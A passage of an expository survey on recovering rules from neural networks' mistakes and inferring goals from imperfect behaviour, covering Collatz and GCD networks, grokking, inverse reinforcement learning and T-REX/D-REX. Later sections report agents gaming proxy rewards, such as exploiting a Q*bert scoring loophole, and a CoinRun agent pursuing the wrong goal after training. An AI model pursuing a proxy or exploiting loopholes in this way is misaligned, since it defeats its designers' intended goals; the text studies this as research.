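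Charton and Narayanan knew the rule from the start, so they did not have to infer any of this. They sorted the mistakes by dividing each wrong answer by the correct one, which often gave exactly 2, 4 or 8. They also used known properties of Collatz sequences to connect binary endings with numbers of steps. Their study does not show that someone without the rule could have found it.

An outsider with a suitable network probably could, though. They could divide the network's answers by its inputs without knowing the correct answers. For large inputs, the ratios would cluster around 3/4, 9/8, 3/8, 27/16 and a few other values, all powers of 3 divided by powers of 2. Fitting a straight line to each cluster would give the formulas in the table. Seeing that all the formulas come from repeating the same two operations would be harder, but 3*n* + 1 is famous, as MD5 was in Alex's case, and that would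 help.

The outsider would then find strange limits on the halving. After one up-step, the base-27 network halved the result until it was odd, but at most three times. After two up-steps it halved at most twice, and after three or four only once. "Halve until the result is odd" is a shorter rule than a table of such limits. The limits also differed between bases and rose during training, which suggests that they came from the networks rather than the intended rule.

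A simpler version of the task makes this extrapolation easier to see. When Charton and Narayanan asked only for the highest number reached, before any halving, the base-13 network took one up-step for almost every input and was right half the time. Other networks that took up to two up-steps were right 75% of the time, and those that took up to three were right 87.5% of the time. Someone who compared these networks would probably guess that the rule itself has no limit on the number of up-steps.

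How much the mistakes reveal about the rule depends on the network. The base-3 network mostly answers with roughly three quarters of the input, which gives hardly any sign that the rule involves repeated steps. The base-24 network made only 243 mistakes on 100,000 test inputs, and most of those answers were within 3% of the correct one, with the first and last few digits right. These mistakes also reveal little about the steps, but the network's correct answers cover so many cases that an investigator would hardly need the mistakes. The most useful mistakes came from networks whose performance fell between these two.

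### Greatest common divisors in base 10

A clear pattern of mistakes can also lead to a simple rule that is wrong. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. One that read and wrote numbers in base 10 was right for 84.7% of random pairs.

Charton found that a network trained to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers had learned a list of divisors, the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, and answered with the largest one that divided both inputs. A network following this pattern answers 5 for 45 and 60, when the correct answer is 15, because the last digits show that both numbers are divisible by 5 but not that both are divisible by 3. It answers 1 for 14 and 21, when the correct answer is 7, because last digits don't show divisibility by 7 either.

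An outsider would find this pattern quickly, because the network gave the same answer to almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor. The outsider might even shorten it to "the greatest common divisor of the two numbers and 400", since 16 × 25 = 400 and the network's answers match this rule for greatest common divisors up to 100. The shorter rule has nearly perfect fidelity, but it is not the target rule.

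A simplicity prior would not correct the error. An investigator who preferred the plain rule would have to treat about 15% of the network's answers as exceptions. With 100,000 random pairs, just specifying which answers are exceptions takes about 60,000 bits, while adding "and 400" to the rule takes a few dozen bits.

The number 400 probably comes from the number base, since 400 and 10 have the same prime factors, 2 and 5. Networks trained in other bases would confirm this. For 45 and 60, the base-2 network's pattern gives 1, the base-10 network's gives 5 and the base-30 network's gives 15. Every answer divides both inputs, and which divisors a network misses depends on the base its inputs are written in. The plain rule, the greatest common divisor, explains all three networks much better than three separate rules with different constants.

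The training history would help too. Charton trained another base-10 network on data with many more small numbers. It learned to recognise 3 as a common divisor within 25 rounds of 300,000 examples, 7 within 220 and 11 within 750. Charton compares this to a sieve, which works through one prime after another. An investigator who saw the network learn the primes roughly in order would expect 13 next, and would have good reason to doubt that the rule stops at any particular prime.

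The network's mistakes depended on its training data. Most random pairs have a small greatest common divisor, so a network that can't tell 1, 3 and 7 apart does best by answering 1. When Charton made all greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 equally common, the base-10 network still sorted pairs by the divisors it could recognise, but its answer for each group became arbitrary. For pairs with no common divisor above 1, it answered 1 at one point in training, 73 two rounds later, then 7, then 13. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in one round. An investigator with only the copy that answers 73 could still learn about the rule from how it grouped the pairs, but not from its answers.

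Similarly, the accuracy of the odd-base networks on the Collatz step fell to about zero when Charton and Narayanan made long runs of up-steps as common as short ones in the training data. A network's mistakes may therefore reveal the rule only if the simplest cases are the most common in its training data, so that it defaults to them when it can't identify which case applies.

### A correct mechanism behind memorised answers

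Sometimes the correct rule is already forming inside a network while its answers to new questions are still wrong. The best-known case is the network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out its method in detail:

1. Turn each input *a* into the angle 2π*fa*/113, where *f* is a whole number called the frequency, and store the cosine and sine of the angle.
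2. Combine the two inputs using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so the remainder takes care of itself.
3. For each possible answer *c*, calculate the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. It equals 1 if *c* is correct.
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the results and choose the answer with the highest total.

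Their main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the correct remainder is 37. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the network's error substantially, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. The network was already almost always right, so this mainly made it more confident in correct answers. Still, the result shows that the parts of the output outside the mechanism were making it slightly worse.

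The same tests on earlier copies of the network are more relevant to recovering a rule. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised its examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to unseen pairs remained poor, but the error of a version restricted to the five key frequencies began to fall. After pass 9,400, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network needed a penalty on large weights, or something similar, to reach this last stage. An investigator who looked only at the network's answers would therefore have seen memorisation for thousands of passes while the correct method was already forming inside it.

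Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the finished network, but someone with only an early copy would have had to pick them out of 56. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks frequencies by their strength in a network's own first layer, which requires no later copy. For remainders after division by 31, keeping only the strongest frequencies, 6.7 on average, was enough to regain 95% of a conventionally trained network's test accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds because there are only 15 frequencies to choose from and these networks had finished training.

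### Heuristics or an algorithm in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers disagree about whether they learn a method or a collection of tricks. Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics". In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represented numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line for overall size, and argued that the models added numbers by rotation, much as the remainder network does.

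To test the representation, they replaced a model's internal values for one of the numbers with values calculated from the circles and the line. This preserved most of the original values' effect on the answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They acknowledge that rotation could be one of several methods the models use together.

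The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic, but its response also follows a wave with a period of 10. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the question as open. It lists *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, among the papers that found more structured mechanisms, such as separate pathways for different digits.

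Finding circles inside a model also doesn't establish which rule it learned. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar periodic representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in what they have learned to do with them. Models can also implement the same target rule through different mechanisms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked about cyclic quantities such as months, it first does ordinary addition in base 10 and then converts the result. For five months after October, that would mean adding 10 and 5 to get 15, then converting 15 to March. The small remainder network does the addition and conversion at the same time.

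The mistakes of these models show why it is risky to explain a pattern too quickly. GPT-J got 19.5% of additions of numbers below 100 wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was exactly ten too low 46% of the time and exactly ten too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model was forgetting to carry the 1, as most people would guess. That would make answers that are ten too low more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no significant difference.

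They attribute the mistakes to the final stage, where the model scores possible answers. The scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten above or below the correct sum also score highly. Smaller numbers score slightly higher, so answers that are ten too low are more common than answers that are ten too high. We can therefore learn something from the pattern about how GPT-J chooses its output, but almost nothing about the rule of addition.

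Whether a language model contains a better rule than its answers suggest seems to depend on the task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how models close one to four nested parentheses in computer code. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time on its own, compared with 96% for the whole model. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten of the most reliable heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Less reliable parts of the model had outweighed the correct mechanism.

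The same treatment helped much less with arithmetic. It raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 14% to 35% on multiplication and from 25% to 32% on addition, and left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition. This fits the view that these models have no exact method to uncover, but the evidence is weak because Rai and colleagues strengthened only attention heads here, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J does addition mostly outside its attention heads. Rai and colleagues also used correct answers to decide which parts were reliable, which an investigator who didn't know the rule could not do.

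### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes are most informative when they are structured and nested, and when the order of learning is visible. The Collatz networks meet all three conditions. A few formulas produce both their right and wrong answers, the inputs that the better networks get wrong are mostly a subset of those that the weaker ones get wrong, and the networks learn new cases in the same order in every base.

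Even perfectly regular mistakes can support the wrong rule when taken by themselves, as those of the base-10 network for greatest common divisors did. The investigator also needs a second network, or an earlier copy of the same one, to see which parts of the pattern change.

The networks being compared should also differ in how much they have learned. The base-15 and base-17 Collatz networks were both about 81% accurate. Both were wrong on 16,955 of 100,000 test inputs, and just one was wrong on another 2,048. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3,000. A majority vote among such networks would repeat their shared mistakes. Comparing either of them with the base-11 network is much more informative, because it shows how the limits on the number of steps change.

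Mistakes provide little evidence about the rule when they reflect only imprecision, like the wrong middle digits in base 24 or the mistakes near curved boundaries in Casper's number-pair puzzle. The same is true when the network picks arbitrarily among several answers, as with the 73.

An investigator can test a rule inferred from mistakes without knowing any correct answers, by using it to predict how the mistakes will change. Someone who had studied only the base-11 Collatz network could predict that, with more training, a network would start to halve twice for numbers ending in 1101, changing its answer from (3*n* + 1)/4 to (3*n* + 1)/8. This happened in the bases where training got further. For the base-10 network, the rule with 400 in it predicts that further training will change nothing. If a later copy answered 3 for even one pair, that would refute the rule.

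## Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

The base-10 network for greatest common divisors was wrong about 15% of the time if its rule was the plain greatest common divisor, but almost never wrong if the rule included the number 400. An investigator has to assume a rule before calling an answer a mistake. For a trained network, the training labels can help identify the rule. An observer of a person or a robot has no labels for the goal, so they have to infer the goal and the mistakes together.

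### What makes an answer a mistake

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus" that gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every answer the person has given fits both operations, so Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant "plus".

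People's *dispositions*, such as answering 125 when asked for 68 + 57, can't determine which function they mean, because dispositions include errors. Someone who habitually forgets to carry would answer 115. If dispositions determined the function, this person would mean some unusual function and always compute it correctly, so systematic mistakes would be impossible. Dispositions are also finite, because most numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

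The same problem arises for a calculator. Its wires can melt or its gears can slip, making it display something other than the sum. Kripke argues that the machine alone doesn't determine whether this is a malfunction. It depends on what the designer intended, since a designer could have wanted a machine that does exactly this.

One reply appeals to *idealised dispositions*, what the person would say with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention. Kripke objected that nobody knows what someone with a much larger brain would say. He also objected that deciding which answers are lapses already requires knowing which function the person meant. Jerry Fodor replied that physicists use laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if such gases existed.

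Another reply is that "plus" is simpler than "quus". Kripke answered that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, whereas the question was what the fact consists of. David Lewis thought that something like simplicity could be part of the fact itself, because some functions are more natural candidates for being meant than others.

Ruth Millikan used a thing's history to explain its function. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. For a calculator, the relevant history is its design, and for a trained network, it is the training data and the trainer's purpose. But a history can also fit several descriptions. For example, a frog's ancestors survived by snapping at flies, which can equally be described as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

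### Inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour mostly use *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to what happens, and searches for a *policy* (a choice of action for every situation) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe the usual Bayesian version, which multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability that an agent with that reward function would have acted as the observed agent did.

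That last probability comes from an error model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common ones:

- *Optimality*: the agent always takes a best action.
- *Boltzmann rationality*, or noisy rationality: the agent takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(*βQ*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally, and *β* measures how reliable the agent is.
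- *Maximal causal entropy*: the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 73% of mornings. Under Boltzmann rationality with *β* = 1, tea must be worth about 1 unit more than coffee to this person, because 73% is about 2.7 times 27% and e¹ is about 2.7. The optimality model can explain this behaviour only if the two drinks are worth exactly the same.

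Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of what happens when the error model is wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed implies that they wanted a walk. In a simulation, a character, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed optimal behaviour with some noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. A model that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, an exaggerated preference for immediate rewards, never assigned this a high probability.

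Checking a model's predictions offers limited protection against inferring the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could easily do worse if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to that goal.

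### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the *easy goal inference problem*, which sets aside practical difficulties. An investigator has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

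More data would not help, because the table is already complete. A more accurate model of the person would not help either, because even a perfect one would reproduce the person's mistakes. Such a model is enough for a machine that only has to copy an expert. To do better than the expert, a machine also needs a way to tell which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep, and only the error model can provide that. The investigator here can already reproduce the behaviour perfectly but still does not know the goal.

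Christiano doubted that anyone could write down such an error model, because people are not rational agents with some noise added. Describing how people's behaviour departs from their goals might be as complicated as describing the behaviour itself. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising might only yield "reproductive success", which most people would not want a machine to pursue for them.

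### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An investigator knows the agent's policy *π* completely and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = *π*.

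By their Theorem 1, for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns *π*. The theorem also includes the claim that any planner capable of producing *π* does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce it under any reward function.

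A drinks machine with two buttons is enough to illustrate this. Someone presses "tea" every morning, and the rewards for tea and coffee can each be anything from −1 to 1. All four of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "tea" whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
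| Confuses the two buttons | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which exist for any behaviour. In the first, the agent wants nothing and acts by rote. In the second, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation, so it counts as perfectly rational, and a person who trips on the stairs is taken to have wanted to trip. The third reverses both the reward and the rationality of the second, so the agent dislikes everything it does and always chooses what it likes least.

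Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. More environments don't resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because its policy already covers every situation.

The theorem also has consequences for a machine that tries to help. *Regret* is the difference between the reward a policy collects and the most it could have collected. If the helper brings tea, and the person's true rewards are −1 for tea and 1 for coffee, the regret is 2, the largest possible. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected reward is 0 and the regret is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy *π*:

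max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × (max over *π*′ and *R* of Reg(*π*′, *R*))

No policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum possible, so the coin toss is the safest choice in this example. This bound is for the worst case over all reward functions, even implausible ones. Anyone who believes that people usually press the button for the drink they want can expect to do much better, but that belief does not come from the behaviour.

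### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results of this kind usually disappear once the investigator prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that this one does not. They measure the complexity *K* of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can obtain the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour: *K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(*π*) − a small constant.
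2. Each degenerate pair consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. Its complexity is at most *K*(*π*) + a small constant.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner reverses the goal, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. If the true explanation is that a person wants to be healthy and pursues this goal fairly well, another explanation of nearly the same length is that the person wants to be ill and pursues that goal badly.

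Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions. They present this claim as a conjecture, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if the accepted explanation were among the simplest, the reversed one would be about equally simple.

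Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it allows mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest. A programming language could have a very short name for the true pair, but only someone who already knew the pair could design such a language.

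Simplicity worked much better for identifying labelling rules than it does for inferring goals. A rule and a network both output labels, so their disagreements can be counted, and a two-part code picked "divisible by 7" over its rivals because each disagreement added bits. A reward function can't be compared with behaviour in this way because it implies no action without a planner. Only the goal and planner together predict behaviour, and an investigator can move complexity from one to the other without penalty.

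Labelling rules would have the same ambiguity if investigators allowed every error model. "Not divisible by 7, with all answers flipped" describes the divisibility network almost as briefly as "divisible by 7". Investigators exclude it by assuming that networks are right more often than wrong, as Angluin and Laird did explicitly. This is easy to justify for a network because training rewards agreement with the labels, and investigators can test it with a few correct labels from elsewhere. They can't run the same test on a person, because nobody can look up correct values of a person's reward function.

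### Learning the biases

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that observation can't supply. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how little an investigator needs to assume. They simulated agents moving around 14 × 14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One kind of agent was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to one of two forms of hyperbolic discounting. They simulated each kind with and without random noise.

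A neural network served as the planner, and training adjusted it together with the reward functions to match the agents' behaviour. All versions assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every grid. One version also used the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. Another used no true rewards but started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by having a perfect planner pursue it and measuring how much true reward the planner collected, as a share of the maximum. The table averages their scores over the six agents without noise and the six with it.

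| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the biases, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn the biases, starting from optimality | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the biases with no further assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning calculation in place of the network | 96% | 48% |

The second-to-last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem: without an assumption that ties the planner to rationality, the inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The learned planners did no better than assuming optimality when agents were biased but not noisy, so most of their advantage came from adapting to noise. The exact calculation, which suits an optimal agent, comfortably beat them on agents without noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planners' imprecision outweighed the benefit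 of their flexibility, but this holds only for agents without noise.

They also tested how often each inferred planner and reward function together predicted an optimal agent's moves after the walls had changed. The version with no further assumption did best, at 72%, even though its reward function earned 3% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of moves, but its reward function earned 98%. Squares with several equally good moves lower these scores, but the ranking is still almost the reverse of what an investigator would need, because choosing between the methods by predictive accuracy would select the reward function that earned 3%.

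Known rewards may be more realistic than they sound. In a later interview with Shah, Filan pointed out that experimenters sometimes pay people in lottery tickets. For anyone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows the reward function for that task and can study the person's biases in it.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

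Sometimes the imperfect evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, because the training maps contain none. The written reward is a proxy for the designer's goal, and a robot that follows it literally may drive through lava.

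Their method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *on the training maps*. If *w*\* stands for the true reward and *w* for the written one, then

P(*w* given *w*\*) ∝ e^(*β* × the true reward that a robot following *w* collects in training).

Applying Bayes' rule to this gives probabilities for *w*\*. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the written reward is equally good evidence for all of them. The value of lava therefore remains uncertain under these probabilities, and the robot plans for the worst case among the likely rewards.

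On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It worked less well when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that could only label squares "dirt", "grass" or "target", because the method then inferred the goal from behaviour planned using those labels instead of the raw measurements.

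This approach uses a system's design history much as Millikan did. It finds the set of goals that training left open, which may be more useful than a confident guess. It doesn't recover the exact goal, because the designer's view of lava can't be inferred from maps without lava. It also makes the robot too cautious, since the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and doesn't cover designers with systematic biases.

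### Doing better than the demonstrator

An investigator who knows which of two imperfect attempts is better has evidence about the goal that does not pass through the planner. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea:

1. Rank a set of demonstrations from worst to best.
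2. Train a network to assign a reward to each moment, so that clips from better demonstrations get higher totals. If two clips have totals *A* and *B*, the network's probability that the second is better is e^*B*/(e^*A* + e^*B*).
3. Train a new agent to maximise the learned reward.

Ranking the demonstrations excludes two of the explanations that simplicity could not. If the agent wanted nothing, every demonstration would have the same total reward, and a reversed goal would rank them backwards. A ranking also allows a new agent to do better than the demonstrations. If they collect one, two and three coins and are ranked in that order, the ranking naturally suggests that coins are good, and a new agent with that goal can collect ten.

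For each of eight Atari games, the T-REX team ranked 12 recordings of a partly trained agent, made at different stages of its training, by their true scores. They then trained a reward network on the ranked recordings, with the on-screen score hidden. A new agent trained to maximise the learned reward beat the best recording in seven of the eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) then removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains a network to copy the demonstrator, then replaces some of the network's actions with random ones. The Atari experiments used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, and recorded the network playing 20 times at each level. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse play, ranks the recordings accordingly and continues like T-REX. With ten demonstrations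 per Atari game and one for each of two simulated robots, it beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks.

| Game | Best recording for T-REX | T-REX | Best recording for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
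| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Both studies trained three agents per task and reported the one with the highest true score, which would be impossible without access to that score. Still, many of the gains are far too large to be explained by this selection. For example, D-REX improved on the best demonstration by 77% and 418% in the robot tasks.

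T-REX also tolerated some ranking errors, in up to about 15% of comparisons on a simulated hopping robot. When crowd workers ranked pairs of Atari recordings, they were only 63% to 88% accurate, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With correctly ranked recordings of human novices instead of partly trained agents, it beat the best human recording in three of five games.

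One of the T-REX robot experiments ranked recordings only by when they occurred in training, on the assumption that later behaviour was better. In most cases this worked about as well as the true ranking. An investigator with saved copies of a model can therefore rank their behaviour by training order instead of relying on a judge, as long as training was improving the model at the intended task.

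Beating the demonstrator does not require the exact goal. The D-REX study proves that a learned reward is good enough if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by more than

*ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂/(1 − *γ*),

where *ε*₁ measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, *ε*₂ is the largest error in the learned reward, and *γ* is the *discount rate*, the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. With *γ* = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step is harmless if the demonstrator falls short by more than 2, plus *ε*₁. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for error than a good one.

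The failures and some of the successes show how far the learned rewards were from the intended goals. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, its predicted rewards matched the true scores poorly, but the new agent happened to find a repeatable trick that made an enemy jump off the edge. The D-REX agent's huge Q\*bert score came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Exploiting it counts as success if the goal was to score points rather than to play the game as its makers intended, but we can't tell from the demonstrations which goal was meant.

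D-REX also assumes that the demonstrator does better than random play. It could learn the wrong goal from an agent that was trying to lose and often failing. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions D-REX's other assumption, that performance steadily declines as noise increases, which may not hold in more complex tasks. It describes a method that uses recordings from demonstrators of different abilities and infers how expert each one is.

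### How wrong an error model can be

Every model of human error is wrong to some degree, so it matters which inaccuracies are harmless. Skalse and Abate determined this exactly for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. They counted an inaccuracy as harmless if the investigator would still infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, or with the same ranking of all policies.

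The optimality model tolerates no inaccuracy. Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more, and leads to the right best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. In the tea example, someone who assumes *β* = 1 when it is really 2 will overestimate how much the person prefers tea, but will still bring tea. To recover the ranking of all policies, however, the investigator can be wrong only about *β*. The maximal causal entropy model also allows only one error when recovering the full ranking, a wrong weight on its bonus for unpredictability.

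This tolerance doesn't cover the systematic errors that worried Christiano. If someone nearly always picks the first item on a menu, even when they would like another more, a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that they prefer whatever is listed first.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Suppose someone takes a cake worth 1 today over a cake worth 1.05 tomorrow, because their discount rate of 0.9 makes tomorrow's cake worth only 0.945 to them now. An observer who assumes no discounting will conclude that they like the second cake less, and will serve them the wrong one when both are available at the same time. Researchers often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily, so this matters in practice. However, Skalse and Abate require exact agreement between policies. They expect a nearly correct discount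 rate to give nearly correct conclusions, but they did not analyse that case.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour would if the investigator knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward. The Collatz networks' mistakes are likewise informative only to someone who understands how they arise.

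### How much the theorem matters in practice

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reconcile this with the theorem by arguing that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Their argument is convincing, and it makes the result less discouraging. If people largely share such assumptions, an investigator could try to find them and build them into the inference method.

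Shah compared the need for assumptions to the philosophical problem of induction. Past data can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and scientists manage by relying on assumptions they can't prove. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a bad assumption about the sun eventually leads to a failed prediction, whereas a planner and reward function with the wrong goal can predict behaviour perfectly for ever.

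In the same interview, Shah mostly agreed with Filan that noisy rationality is a reasonable default, since a model mainly needs to give every action some probability and better actions a higher one. Shah also doubted that learning biases from behaviour would matter much for advanced AI. A helpful system asked to design a city would read about cities, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person in charge. It would learn only a small part of what it knew from watching people act.

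Asking people what they want adds evidence, but the theorem still applies without further assumptions, because answers are also behaviour. People misjudge their own motives, and their answers change with the wording of a question. Treating answers as mostly sincere and correct is also a normative assumption, although few people would object to it.

A policy also leaves out how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. In this game the two goals are exact opposites, but they lead to the same move.

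Alice's decision procedure either estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. An investigator who could read the procedure would know which goal Alice had, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was one. That is a small assumption in a program with helpful variable names, but in a brain or a trained network, the investigator has to work out what each internal quantity stands for.

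## Recovering the goals of imperfectly trained AI agents

Unlike an observer of people, an investigator studying an AI agent often has a written reward function and access to the agent's internals. How much these help depends on how the agent falls short. It may pursue the intended goal clumsily, like a robot that goes to the right shelf but drops the box. Or it may competently pursue a proxy goal that matches the intended goal only in training. When an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there, researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

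### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

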